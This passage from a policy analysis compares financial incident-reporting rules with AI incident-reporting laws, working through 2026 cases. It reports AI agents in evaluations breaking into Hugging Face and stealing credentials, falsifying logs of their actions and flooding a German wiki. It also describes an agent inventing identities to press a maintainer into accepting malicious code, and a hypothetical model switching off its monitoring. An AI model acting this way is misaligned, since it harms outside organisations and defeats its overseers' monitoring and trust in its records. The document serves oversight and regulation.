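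Their test of these criteria is less convincing than the design. They wrote the criteria, chose the ten cases and judged the results themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might judge differently. Escalation on grounds of severity requires level 4 on their scale. They report that two of the cases they escalated, one about sexualised deepfakes and one about psychological harm to chatbot users, did not reach level 4 in any single category of harm on the scale's numerical descriptions. Elsewhere they put the deepfakes at level 4 or 5 in aggregate. So even careful assessors with plenty of time had trouble measuring severity.

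It may be easier to judge severity by facts about the model and its controls than by measuring harm. Four candidates are an unauthorised action outside the test environment, the loss of weights, the failure of a safeguard the developer named in advance, and the number of linked agents. They give the following results for the cases discussed so far, including the hypothetical model that switched off its monitoring for forty minutes.

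| Case | Unauthorised action outside | Weights lost | Named safeguard failed | Linked agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes | No sign of it | Yes, if the developer had named network isolation | About 1,200, of which about 700 attacked |
| German wiki | Yes | No sign of it | Probably the same one | Many, exact number unknown |
| RubyGems | Disputed | No sign of it | Unclear | Unknown |
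| Monitoring switched off | No | Unknown for forty minutes | Yes | One |

**Unauthorised action outside the test environment** is a criterion that fits the 2026 cases well, and a developer can often establish it from network records within hours of checking them. But it nearly repeats the definition of the event, so it does little to separate serious cases from trivial ones. An agent that downloads a public file without permission meets it, and so does one that takes over a company's servers. The criterion would need grades, perhaps based on whether the agent got past another organisation's access controls or obtained credentials that would let it return.

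Loss of model weights is the best candidate for an automatic reporting trigger. Nobody can recall a copied file, and whoever has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Such losses are also rare enough that an authority could ask for a report every time. This trigger would have covered none of the incidents in the table, however, and it would not apply to models whose weights are already public.

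An incident could be reportable when a named safeguard fails. Under DORA's first step, a bank similarly has to identify its critical functions before it can say whether an incident affected one. A developer could list the controls on which its safety claims depend, such as network isolation, monitoring of agents and the ability to shut a model down. It could then measure a failure much as a bank measures downtime, for instance by the number of minutes without monitoring or the share of agents that ran unmonitored. A limit of, say, ten minutes would exclude the brief lapses and include the hypothetical model. The rule would also have to cover safeguards that were never switched on, because OpenAI was not running its monitoring software on the evaluations that led to the intrusion.

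**Number of linked agents.** This count is better used to describe an incident in a later report than to decide whether to send the first one. It resembles DORA's count of clients, and coordination among hundreds of agents is clearly worse than one agent's odd behaviour. But a percentage threshold would be misleading. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and the 700 attackers were only a few per cent of them, so DORA's figure of 10% would have missed them. A fixed number would miss a single agent that stole the weights. It is also unclear what links two agents. A shared message board is an obvious link, but two agents might also follow the same instructions on a website without ever communicating.

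None of these criteria would work as the only test, but they could be combined as DORA combines its own. The loss of weights, or entry into another organisation's protected systems, could be enough alone, as malicious access is for a bank. A safeguard failure could qualify when it occurs with another sign of seriousness, such as several agents acting together or the model concealing what it did. The first thresholds would be guesses, but if the authority set them low enough to receive some reports, it could revise them, as the EBA did.

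DORA's rule on recurring incidents would need less change to work for AI. A monthly check for a shared root cause might have connected the activity on the German wiki with that at RubyGems before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. NIS2's version would not have helped, since it adds up only financial losses. Deciding what counts as a shared root cause would be hard, because the immediate cause may have been a different flaw in each case, while the underlying cause, agents with internet access and a reason to cheat, was the same. Gomez and colleagues deal with this by distinguishing technical causes, causes in the model's capabilities and causes in the context of use.

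Adding incidents together does not help with harms that have no clear beginning. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Such a condition would either count as a permanent incident or never be reported. They suggest adapting how banks monitor fraud. A bank expects some losses and raises an alarm when they exceed a set tolerance. A developer could similarly report an unusual rise in the share of users showing these risk factors. Developers currently define these harms differently, so an authority would have no common baseline for comparison.

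A developer can therefore measure the severity of many AI incidents reasonably soon if the criteria are mostly yes-or-no facts about controls and access rather than counts of harm, so the second premise of the argument for copying finance partly holds. Some facts take longer to establish than others. On 20 July, the day it found the stolen credentials, OpenAI had good evidence that its agents had entered Hugging Face's systems. The number of agents involved came from outside investigators who did not start work until 29 July.

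## When the clock starts and what each report contains

A deadline of 24 hours means little until one knows what starts the clock. The financial rules use three different starting points:

- awareness, when the firm knows that something has gone wrong
- classification, when the firm has compared the incident with the legal criteria and concluded that it meets them
- determination, when the firm has judged the incident to be material, without fixed criteria to go by

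The firm itself makes the classification or determination, so starting the clock there gives it time to investigate first. A supervisor can check a classification more easily than a determination. If a bank's payments failed for three hours, its records show when the outage passed DORA's two-hour threshold. It is harder to establish when a sensible banker should have judged an incident to be material.

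### The three financial clocks

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025), which sets DORA's reporting deadlines, requires a firm to send an initial notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the initial notification, even if nothing has changed, and the firm must update it once normal business resumes. The final report is due a month after the latest intermediate report. A firm that cannot meet a deadline must tell the authority beforehand and explain why.

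NIS2 requires an organisation to send an early warning within 24 hours of "becoming aware of the significant incident", in the text reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Cybersecurity risk-management measures and reporting obligations*. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report is due a month after that notification. The wording does not settle whether the clock starts when the organisation knows about the incident or only when it also knows that the incident is significant.

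The US bank notification rule gives a bank 36 hours to notify its regulator after determining that a notification incident has occurred. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC first proposed starting the clock when the bank believed "in good faith" that one had occurred, but changed this after commenters called it too subjective. They expect a bank to take a reasonable time to reach its determination, for instance when an incident happens at night. One commenter wanted the clock to start only after the bank had also ended the threat and protected its assets, which could have delayed the notice until it was no longer useful.

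The invented Belgian bank from the discussion of thresholds shows how these deadlines differ. Its payments stopped at 9:00 on a Tuesday, and 52,000 had failed by 12:30. If they failed at an even rate, the incident passed DORA's limit of 10% of daily transactions at about 11:40, after passing the limit for downtime. Suppose the bank noticed the fault at once and classified it as major at noon. Its first notice under DORA would be due at 16:00 that day, and its early warning under NIS2 at 9:00 on Wednesday. If the bank also judged the outage material at noon, the American notice would be due at the end of Wednesday.

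Late classification weakens DORA's 24-hour limit. A firm that classifies an incident as major after that time has four hours from the classification to report it. This is fair to a firm whose incident grew worse on the third day, but a slow firm can also benefit, because the article on deadlines sets no outer limit on how long classification may take.

### How little the first notice contains

Under DORA, the initial notification must describe the incident and give the times the firm detected and classified it. It must also state which criteria the incident met, which member states it affected, how the firm discovered it and whether the firm activated its business continuity plan. The firm must include the incident's origin only if it knows it.

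Firms provide most of the detail in the intermediate report. They state when the incident began, which business processes and equipment it affected, how it affected clients' financial interests and what temporary repairs they have made. If there was an attacker, they also describe the techniques used and any technical traces that would help others recognise the same attack. The root cause, the costs and the permanent repair can wait for the final report. It makes sense to ask for the time of detection before the time of occurrence, since a firm usually knows when it noticed an intruder well before it knows when the intruder arrived.

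The European Commission chose this order to alert the authority early and limit paperwork for staff who are busy with the repair, which are also the reasons for NIS2's stages. In NIS2's early warning, the organisation indicates whether it suspects a malicious or unlawful act and whether other countries could be affected. According to the online guide *NIS2*, the 72-hour notification adds a first assessment of severity and impact, and the final report adds the root cause and the measures taken.

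The American notice is simpler still. The bank only has to tell its regulator, by email or telephone, that a notification incident has occurred, with no form and no second report. Commenters asked for more time, either 48 hours or 72 to match the EU's data protection law and the cybersecurity rule of New York's Department of Financial Services. One wanted at least five business days for banks with less than $20 billion in assets. The agencies rejected these requests, saying that many of the rules with longer deadlines demanded specific information, while theirs required no assessment or analysis. They also said they did not generally expect to take supervisory action over a mistaken notice.

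European firms also pushed for more time to report. When the supervisory authorities consulted on the DORA standards, they accepted most of the changes that firms proposed. They shortened the form, relaxed the rules for weekends and counted each later deadline from the previous report instead of from classification. They estimated that the new way of counting gave firms up to 24 more hours for the intermediate report and at least 72 more for the final one. The gain for the intermediate report is usually below 24 hours, because a firm that sends its initial notification within four hours of classification gains at most four hours. Smaller firms can now send a report due on a weekend by noon on the next working day, but banks, trading venues and other important firms can do this only for the final report.

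A firm that recovers quickly can send two or all three reports together if it meets the deadlines, under the Official Journal of the European Union's *Joint submission of initial notification, intermediate and final reports* (2025). The Belgian bank had restored its payments by 12:30, so it could send the first two reports together at 16:00.

There is little evidence on how well the deadlines work. The European Supervisory Authorities published no figure for how many first notices in 2025 arrived on time. Some final reports were still missing in February 2026. The authorities also found several versions of the same report for some incidents and had to add markers to their database to identify the latest one. They planned to help national authorities find overdue cases during 2026. Staged reporting gives an authority information earlier, but somebody has to track thousands of unfinished files.

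### The deadlines for AI developers

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and gives no number of days. The Code of Practice supplies the numbers for companies that sign it. In the copy of the text published by Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, the first report is due within a period that depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
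- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- ten days for a person's death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights

The clock starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's *involvement* in the incident. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. All the deadlines for the first report allow for "exceptional circumstances".

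A stolen file has a shorter reporting deadline than a death, which makes sense if the purpose is containment. A failing electricity grid or an active intruder can do more damage by the next day, while a death linked to a chatbot may take days to connect with the model. Ten days is still a long time to wait for a report of a death, because other users could be at risk from the same fault.

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It may amend its report when it learns more, but does not have to. New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Hochul announced it in December 2025, gives a developer 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred. The Department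 of Financial Services, which will house the state's new AI office, already uses the same deadline and starting point in its cybersecurity rule for financial firms.

| Rule | What starts the clock | First notice | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Classification, with a limit from awareness | 4 hours from classification, at most 24 from awareness | 72 hours after the first notice; final report a month after the latest intermediate one |
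| NIS2 | Awareness | 24 hours | 72 hours from awareness; final report a month later |
| US bank notification rule | Determination | 36 hours | None |
| Code of Practice | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| SB 53 | Discovery | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | Optional amendment |

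### What the AI forms leave out

The European Commission published a reporting template for general-purpose models with systemic risk on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), the template's fields follow the information listed in the Code. The first report must cover seven of the nine items listed: the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, the developer's response and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. The root cause and any related patterns, such as data on near misses, can follow later. The developer notes anything it does not yet know.

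The table compares these items with DORA's fields and with the four items on California's form. "Initial", "intermediate" and "final" refer to the stage at which the information is first due.

| Information | DORA | Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the incident | Intermediate | Initial | Yes |
| Date of detection | Initial | Not listed | Not listed |
| Why the incident is reportable | Initial | Not listed | Yes |
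| How the firm discovered it | Initial | Not listed | Not listed |
| What the firm has done about it | Intermediate | Initial | Not listed |
| Technical traces of an attacker | Intermediate | Not listed | Not listed |
| Root cause | Final | Final | Not listed |
| Costs and losses | Final | Not listed | Not listed |
| Data on near misses | Not listed | Final | Not listed |
| Whether it involved internal use of a model | Not applicable | Not listed | Yes |

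The most serious omission is the date of detection. The Code's clock starts at awareness of the incident and California's at discovery, but neither list of required contents includes that date. An authority could therefore receive a complete report and be unable to tell whether it was late. It could ask for the date, whereas DORA's supervisors receive it in the first notice.

*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, criticises another gap in the Commission's template, the lack of a clear field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. DORA's form begins with such a field, and the *Final report on RTS and ITS on content, format, timelines and procedures* lists a fourth option for an incident that the reporting firm has reclassified as not major. An AI developer that raised a false alarm would need a similar way to withdraw it.

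Both gaps should be easy to fix because the Commission had already dealt with them in its draft form for high-risk AI systems, the *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025). The form asks for the report's stage and has separate fields for the date of detection and the date when the manufacturer realised the incident was reportable. If those two dates were far apart, a supervisor would know to start by asking about the delay.

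One advantage of the AI template over a bank's form is its attention to evidence. According to act legal's summary, the Commission reasons that information about the events leading up to an incident is often scattered and easily lost or overwritten by the time a provider learns of the incident. Providers should therefore keep records before anything goes wrong, and the Code requires them to keep the relevant documents for at least five years. This focus on evidence suits cases like the July intrusion, in which some agents falsified the record of their own actions. Adding a field for gaps in the logs or signs of tampering would help.

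### The Hugging Face intrusion under five clocks

To compare the deadlines, suppose that each of the five rules had applied to OpenAI and covered the intrusion. OpenAI found the stolen credentials on Monday 20 July. Suppose also that it found them at noon and concluded at 18:00 that it had to report the event (both times are invented). If it filed each report as late as the rules allowed, the dates would be as follows.

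| Rule | First notice due | Second report due | Final report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | 20 July, 22:00 | 23 July, 22:00 | 24 August, noon (23 August is a Sunday) |
| NIS2 | 21 July, noon | 23 July, noon | 23 August |
| US bank notification rule | 22 July, 06:00 | None | None |
| Code of Practice, as a cybersecurity breach | 25 July | 22 August | 60 days after resolution |
| SB 53 | 4 August | None | None |

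OpenAI told the public on 21 July. If it told the AI Office the same day, it was well within the Code's five days and would clearly have missed only DORA's deadline. Its later publications fit the financial sector's reporting stages fairly well, so once OpenAI knew what had happened, it could have worked to a bank's deadlines. If it had filed its 28 July corrections as an updated intermediate report, DORA's final report would have been due on 28 August, two days after OpenAI published its technical report.

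The Code's starting point is useful here because OpenAI learned the relevant facts on different dates. It knew of the attack by 17 July and of unusual activity on its own network on 19 July, but had reason to connect its models with the attack only on 20 July. If the clock started when a developer became aware of "the incident", people could argue for any of the three dates.

But OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. The next table shows when each first notice would have been due if one of these signs had started the clock, assuming the same times of day.

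| Event that starts the clock | DORA | NIS2 | US rule | Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: staff trace a security alert to the evaluation | 27 June | 28 June | 29 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July: staff find that agents control an internal service | 5 July | 6 July | 7 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: staff find the stolen credentials | 20 July | 21 July | 22 July | 25 July | 4 August |

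If the clock had started on 5 July, all three financial deadlines would have passed before 8 July, when OpenAI's account of the intrusion begins. The Code's notice would have been due the day before agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers. California's notice would have been due a week after the intrusion ended, on the day OpenAI in fact discovered it.

A short deadline could therefore have mattered a great deal, but only if the events of 5 July had to be reported. At the time, they looked like an internal outage with a worrying cause. An authority could have learned from a notice that agents in a hacking test had taken over a service they were not supposed to control, but not that Hugging Face was a target. The authority might then have asked what would change before the evaluations resumed on 7 July, though it may not have known to ask.

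The clock was simpler for Hugging Face itself, which detected the intruder in the week beginning Monday 13 July and announced the attack that Thursday. If it detected the intruder on Monday, NIS2's early warning would have been due on Tuesday and the fuller notification on Thursday. The company did not yet know whose agents had carried out the attack, but none of the first notices in finance would have required that information.

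### The German wiki

In the wiki case, the length of the deadline made much less difference. Reuters published the story on 4 September, 103 days after the agents' first posts on DseWiki. OpenAI officials had known of the activity for some weeks by then. Suppose they learned of it on 14 August. The table compares this with detection after one week, assuming that the event was reportable and that the clock started when OpenAI became aware of it.

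| OpenAI becomes aware | Deadline | First notice due | Days since the first posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May | 24 hours | 1 June | 8 |
| 31 May | 15 days | 15 June | 22 |
| 14 August | 24 hours | 15 August | 83 |
| 14 August | 15 days | 29 August | 97 |

Noticing the activity promptly would have brought the report forward by nearly eleven weeks, compared with two weeks from shortening the deadline from 15 days to one. A developer with good monitoring and California's 15-day deadline would have reported two months before a developer with poor monitoring and a bank's one-day deadline.

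The date of OpenAI's report is unknown, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was late. If OpenAI learned of the activity on 14 August, a 15-day period ended on 29 August. If it learned a week later, the period ended on 5 September, the day it publicly acknowledged the case.

The clock may also never have started. An awareness clock would have started once someone at OpenAI knew about the agents, but a classification clock would also have required someone to decide that a large amount of text on a neglected website was a serious incident. Under a rule like DORA's, a developer that believed in good faith that the event fell outside the definition could have kept investigating for months without missing a deadline. The Code's deadline would also depend on how the harm was classified, with five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for harm to property.

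### Hours or days

The case for a deadline in hours is that other people may still be able to protect themselves. A stolen password stops working once its owner replaces it, but Hugging Face had to find out which passwords the agents had taken while OpenAI held a copy of them. The agents had also used accounts on four other services, whose owners OpenAI was still notifying on 28 July. AI agents give people less time to protect themselves than most human intruders do. The Code's five-day deadline is about twice as long as the agents spent inside Hugging Face's systems.

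The case for allowing days to report is that the first account is often wrong. OpenAI's first announcement was wrong about one of its models and about the agents' main motive. An authority that relied on it to warn other developers would have warned them about the wrong thing. The people best able to correct the account were also containing the incident. Hurried reports also produce false alarms. Payment firms, for example, had to downgrade about a quarter of their incidents.

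These are mainly objections to a detailed report. A developer can tell an authority within 24 hours that its agents have entered another company's systems, and which company the credentials belong to, without knowing why they did it. The Code makes early notice harder than necessary by calling for the chain of events, the evidence and recommendations to the authorities in the first report. Such a report is closer to DORA's intermediate report, and a few days is a reasonable time to write it. It would be better to require a brief notice first, given by email or telephone as in American banking, and due within a day. The notice would need only the time of detection, the systems affected, whether the activity had stopped and a person to call.

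An early notice should be compulsory only where someone can use it quickly, for example after an intrusion into another organisation or the theft of model weights. A slow rise in psychological harm among chatbot users is also serious, but an authority would gain little from hearing about it immediately. The Code's tiers and California's 24-hour rule already make this kind of distinction. However, California's rule requires an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so password theft would not usually qualify.

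### A duty to look and to decide

None of these deadlines helps if the developer does not notice the event. A developer can gain time by not looking for incidents if the clock starts at awareness, or by being slow to classify them if it starts at classification. Banks are less able to gain time in these ways because their customers complain and DORA separately requires them to monitor their systems.

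The Code of Practice partly imposes a duty to look for incidents. Signatories must check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents, and must make it easier for users and other third parties to report them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) treats these as additional measures for tracking incidents. These checks and reports might have helped with the wiki, whose moderator was deleting the agents' pages in June. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that the Code suggests monitoring public forums. But the Code doesn't require this, and the suggestion appears in a measure about models already on the market, whereas the best documented incidents of 2026 began in training or evaluation. SB 53 sets no comparable duty, though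 OpenAI has asked California to add one.

For agents in development, monitoring inside the company is more useful. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring software would have given more than a day's warning of the Hugging Face breach. A law could require such monitoring whenever agents have the tools to attack other systems. Without that requirement, the third premise of the argument for copying finance, that the firm notices the event promptly, is an assumption that several of the 2026 cases contradict.

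Monitoring also has to lead to a decision. OpenAI staff saw warning signs in late May and again on 27 June, when they advised that there was no need to stop the run. Whether "the company" was aware of the signs on those dates is debatable, since only a few employees knew about them. Lawmakers could avoid this argument by treating what any responsible team knows as the company's knowledge, and by requiring a written classification within, say, 24 hours of any of these signals: unauthorised internet access, administrator-level control of a system outside the task, or possession of someone else's credentials.

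The list would have to be short, because a company running tens of thousands of agents will see many alerts. Staff could also misclassify an event, as they arguably did on 27 June. But with a written decision, the next team to see an alert could have compared it with that decision, which might have kept the evaluations switched off on 5 July.

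## Who reports, to which authority, and how duplicates are handled

Until 20 July, Hugging Face and OpenAI were each investigating part of the same incident without knowing it. A law that requires someone to look for, classify and report incidents must specify who. In finance, that is the licensed firm, even when a supplier is at fault. The AI laws place the duty on the supplier instead, and some of the people who know most about the 2026 incidents work for neither the supplier nor its customers.

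### The bank reports, even when a supplier failed

Under DORA, a bank must report a major incident to its national supervisor whatever the cause. The supervisor can inspect the bank and order changes, and the bank knows which customers could not make payments. A software supplier on another continent may have no licence or supervisor and may not know much about what its customers use its product for, although it often knows what went wrong well before the bank does.

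On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world, 8.5 million by Microsoft's estimate, including those of banks, airlines and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but many customers had to repair their machines by hand. DORA did not yet apply. If it had, each bank would have counted its own affected clients and hours of downtime, and reported the outage only if it was major for that bank. A bank whose branch computers crashed while its app kept working might have had nothing to report. Supervisors would have received many reports of the same event, but none from CrowdStrike, which would have had no reporting duty under DORA.

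DORA offers a partial remedy. A firm can have a supplier send its reports, although the firm remains responsible for them, and the supplier may cover several firms in one report. The conditions are strict:

- the incident began at the supplier
- every firm in the report has classified the incident as major
- the firms are in one member state and have the same supervisor
- the supervisor has allowed firms of that kind to combine their reports

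The large banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly must always report for themselves, as must trading venues and central counterparties. Suppose an outage is major for 40 banks in one country, and the ECB directly supervises four of them. If the other 36 all have an arrangement with the supplier, it can file one report for them, and the supervisor receives five reports instead of 40. Joint reporting suits a company that runs the systems of many small savings banks. It would have helped less with the CrowdStrike outage, because CrowdStrike would have needed an agreement with each bank and a separate report for each country.

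The US bank notification rule requires a bank service provider to notify a contact at each affected bank as soon as possible after it determines that an incident has materially disrupted, or is reasonably likely to materially disrupt, its services for four hours or more. Banks would have learned little from such a notice in the CrowdStrike outage, because their computers had already crashed (and it is debatable whether the rule covers security software). The notice is more useful when a provider finds a fault or an intruder that its customers cannot see.

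### Who knows what about an AI incident

The developer, which has to report under the AI laws, may hold only some of the facts.

| Party | Facts it probably has | Duty under the AI laws in the discussion so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained the model, which safeguards it has, similar behaviour elsewhere | Must report |
| Business using the model | What it asked the model to do, what happened to its customers | None for general-purpose models |
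| Outside evaluator | The test set-up and the agents' transcripts | None |
| Injured third party | What the model damaged or took, and when | None |

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pesticides. It suggests that an authority should take reports from several kinds of people when the information is this scattered. It cites a study of collisions between wildlife and airliners, which estimated that 91% of the collisions were reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that the FAA already had from someone else, so a second report of the same event can be useful.

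People also tend to report to the business they dealt with directly. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. If users of AI behave similarly, a company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model will hear about most problems, and the model's developer will learn of them only if that company passes them on.

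The EU AI Act has such a chain for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications. A business that identifies a serious incident must tell the system's provider first and then the authorities. Article 55 has no equivalent for general-purpose models. Lawmakers could add one by reversing the American banking arrangement, so that a business warns the developer promptly and the developer decides whether to report.

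It would also be useful to make AI developers notify the organisations their incidents affect, as the American arrangement requires of a bank's suppliers. SB 53 requires a developer to tell the state, but not the organisation whose systems its model entered. In the German wiki case, a duty to warn the victim would have required only one email from OpenAI, and might have saved the wiki's operator some of the hours spent cleaning up.

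### An incident at an evaluator

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) neither develops nor sells frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge it ran 122 times in July 2026 with seven models from other organisations. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour. It then found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

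In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had the transcripts, while GitHub, which hosts the project, had the account records, and the maintainer had seen the malicious code. Anthropic and OpenAI are the companies with duties under the AI laws, but they had not run the test. AISI notified GitHub, contacted other affected parties and worked with both developers on the investigation. AISI does not mention a report to a regulator in its account.

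Probably nobody was required to report the incident. AISI is not a provider under the AI Act. Even if AISI told Anthropic what had happened, Anthropic had no apparent duty to report it under the Code of Practice, because none of the harms listed there had occurred. SB 53's provision on deception doesn't fit either, because the agent was deceiving a stranger on GitHub rather than its own developer.

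A better rule would require the organisation running the agents to send the first notice, because it can stop them and has the logs. That organisation would also have to tell the developer, which could check whether the model behaves the same way elsewhere. Evaluators work in several countries and some are small, so a statute may not reach them all, but developers could require the notice by contract before giving anyone a model without its usual filters. This might discourage some testing, though a short notice is a small burden in return for that kind of access.

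### A model that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model on their own computers. The developer receives no logs from them and cannot switch the model off. Requiring the developer to report incidents it discovers therefore has little effect, because it rarely discovers any.

Banks have a similar problem with free software. If a fault in a free database program stops a bank's payments, there may be no supplier with a contract or a support desk. DORA still works because it requires the firm that runs the software to report the incident. For downloadable models, this is therefore a better choice of reporter than the one in the AI laws. A hospital that runs such a model on its own servers would report the harm itself, and the developer would report what it learned from users or its own research.

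This works only for users who obey the law. A criminal who runs a downloaded model will not report what it did, and the victim may not be able to tell which model was used. Hugging Face could not tell at first, even though it had the attacker's traces on its servers. A company that rented out the computers used to run the model might know more. SB 1047 would have put duties on such companies, but SB 53 doesn't.

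So lawmakers can name a responsible reporter for most incidents, as the fourth premise of the argument for copying finance requires. That reporter has to be whoever runs the model, with the developer as a second reporter when it has relevant information.

### Regulators and other recipients

Wei and Heim distinguish between reporting systems that aim to learn from incidents and those that aim to hold companies accountable for them. Few systems do both, because someone who expects a fine has a reason not to report. Mandatory reports from companies usually go to a regulator, which can act on them. In one study Wei and Heim cite, laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies took more care.

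Besides their power to punish, regulators have the drawback that they may prefer not to ask for reports, because a long list of accidents can make them look bad. An agency that doesn't regulate the industry has less of its reputation at stake, and people may trust it more. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs an aviation reporting system for the FAA that has received over two million reports since 1975. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, also has no power to regulate airlines, and companies take part in its investigations partly to learn what it finds.

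But NASA's confidential reporting scheme for American railways has mostly failed, even though it has the same trusted recipient. Only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, where developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share information about their models. Trade unions also help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary schemes, and AI companies have almost no unions.

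Wei and Heim compared existing systems and reviewed the literature on them, so they cannot separate the effect of the recipient from the other differences between aviation and rail. They also left out security incidents, in which outsiders attack an AI system, and concentrated on incidents in which the system harms outsiders. The July intrusion was an incident of the latter kind for OpenAI and an ordinary security breach for Hugging Face. Two specialised recipients might each have received only half the information, which is roughly what happened to the two companies.

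The recipients that lawmakers have chosen so far are quite different from each other.

| Recipient | Existing relationship with the reporter | Main advantage | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial supervisor | Licence and regular supervision | Can order changes at the firm | Knows banks better than models |
| National cyber response team | Helps local organisations under attack | Technical help during the incident | Used to victims, not to firms whose product did the harm |
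| California Office of Emergency Services | None as a regulator of AI | Can coordinate an emergency response | Does not supervise developers day to day |
| EU AI Office | Supervises model providers | Specialises in general-purpose models | Few incident reports to learn from so far |
| New York's AI office | Registration of large developers | Part of a department that already receives cyber incident reports | Very new |

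The AI Office may receive more information about each incident. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* lists centralising enforcement for certain general-purpose AI systems there among the changes agreed in 2026. Reports of a fault in a chatbot and of a fault in its underlying model would then be more likely to reach the same people.

New York comes closest to directly testing whether finance's approach can be copied. Governor Hochul signed the final text of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it gives a new office inside the Department of Financial Services power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Kaitlin Asrow, the department's acting head, described it as an extension of the department's existing work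 in finance, in GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*.

The New York Department of Financial Services has years of experience with 72-hour cyber notices from banks and insurers, and large AI developers will have to register with it, so it will know whom to contact. If a model's failure disrupted a bank in New York, the developer and the bank would both report to the department, which could combine their accounts. No EU authority is in an equivalent position. DORA does not include the AI Office among the bodies to which financial supervisors pass their reports.

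The department lacks experience with models. DIGIT made its first full-time appointment only in September, just over three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It opened its registration portal on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later the state attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). DIGIT will also have enforcement powers of its own, as the law firm Davis Polk points out, so this division of labour differs from the one between NASA and the FAA.

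New York will also accept reports from any member of the public through the same channel that frontier developers use, according to the provision quoted by the insurance publisher IRMI. An open-source maintainer who received malicious code from an AI agent could report it there, but the form includes a question about why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which someone unfamiliar with the law may find hard to answer.

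### Duplicate reports in Europe

DORA replaces NIS2 for financial firms, which removes one duplicate report. A bank reports to its financial supervisor, which passes the information to the national cyber authorities. A member state may also require some firms to send a copy to its incident response team. If the incident exposed personal data, the bank must normally still notify the data protection authority within 72 hours under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

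An international bank may have to report the same incident in several countries. In April 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a common format called the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange, or FIRE. It defines shared fields so that "time of detection", for instance, can mean the same thing on every form. Each authority decides how much of it to use, if any, and keeps its own thresholds and deadlines. Where authorities use the format, a bank could reuse its answers, but it would still have to work out whether to report in each country.

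The Commission's Digital Omnibus of November 2025 proposed a single entry point, an online portal run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Firms would submit reports there, and the portal would forward them to the right national authorities. The law firm Alston & Bird lists the GDPR, NIS2, DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital parts, among the laws involved. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* notes that NIS2's reportable events, required contents and deadlines would stay the same. A bank would thus have fewer portals to log in to, but would still have to check each incident against several definitions. Financial firms made a similar complaint in *EU single portal faces battle to unify cyber incident reporting*.

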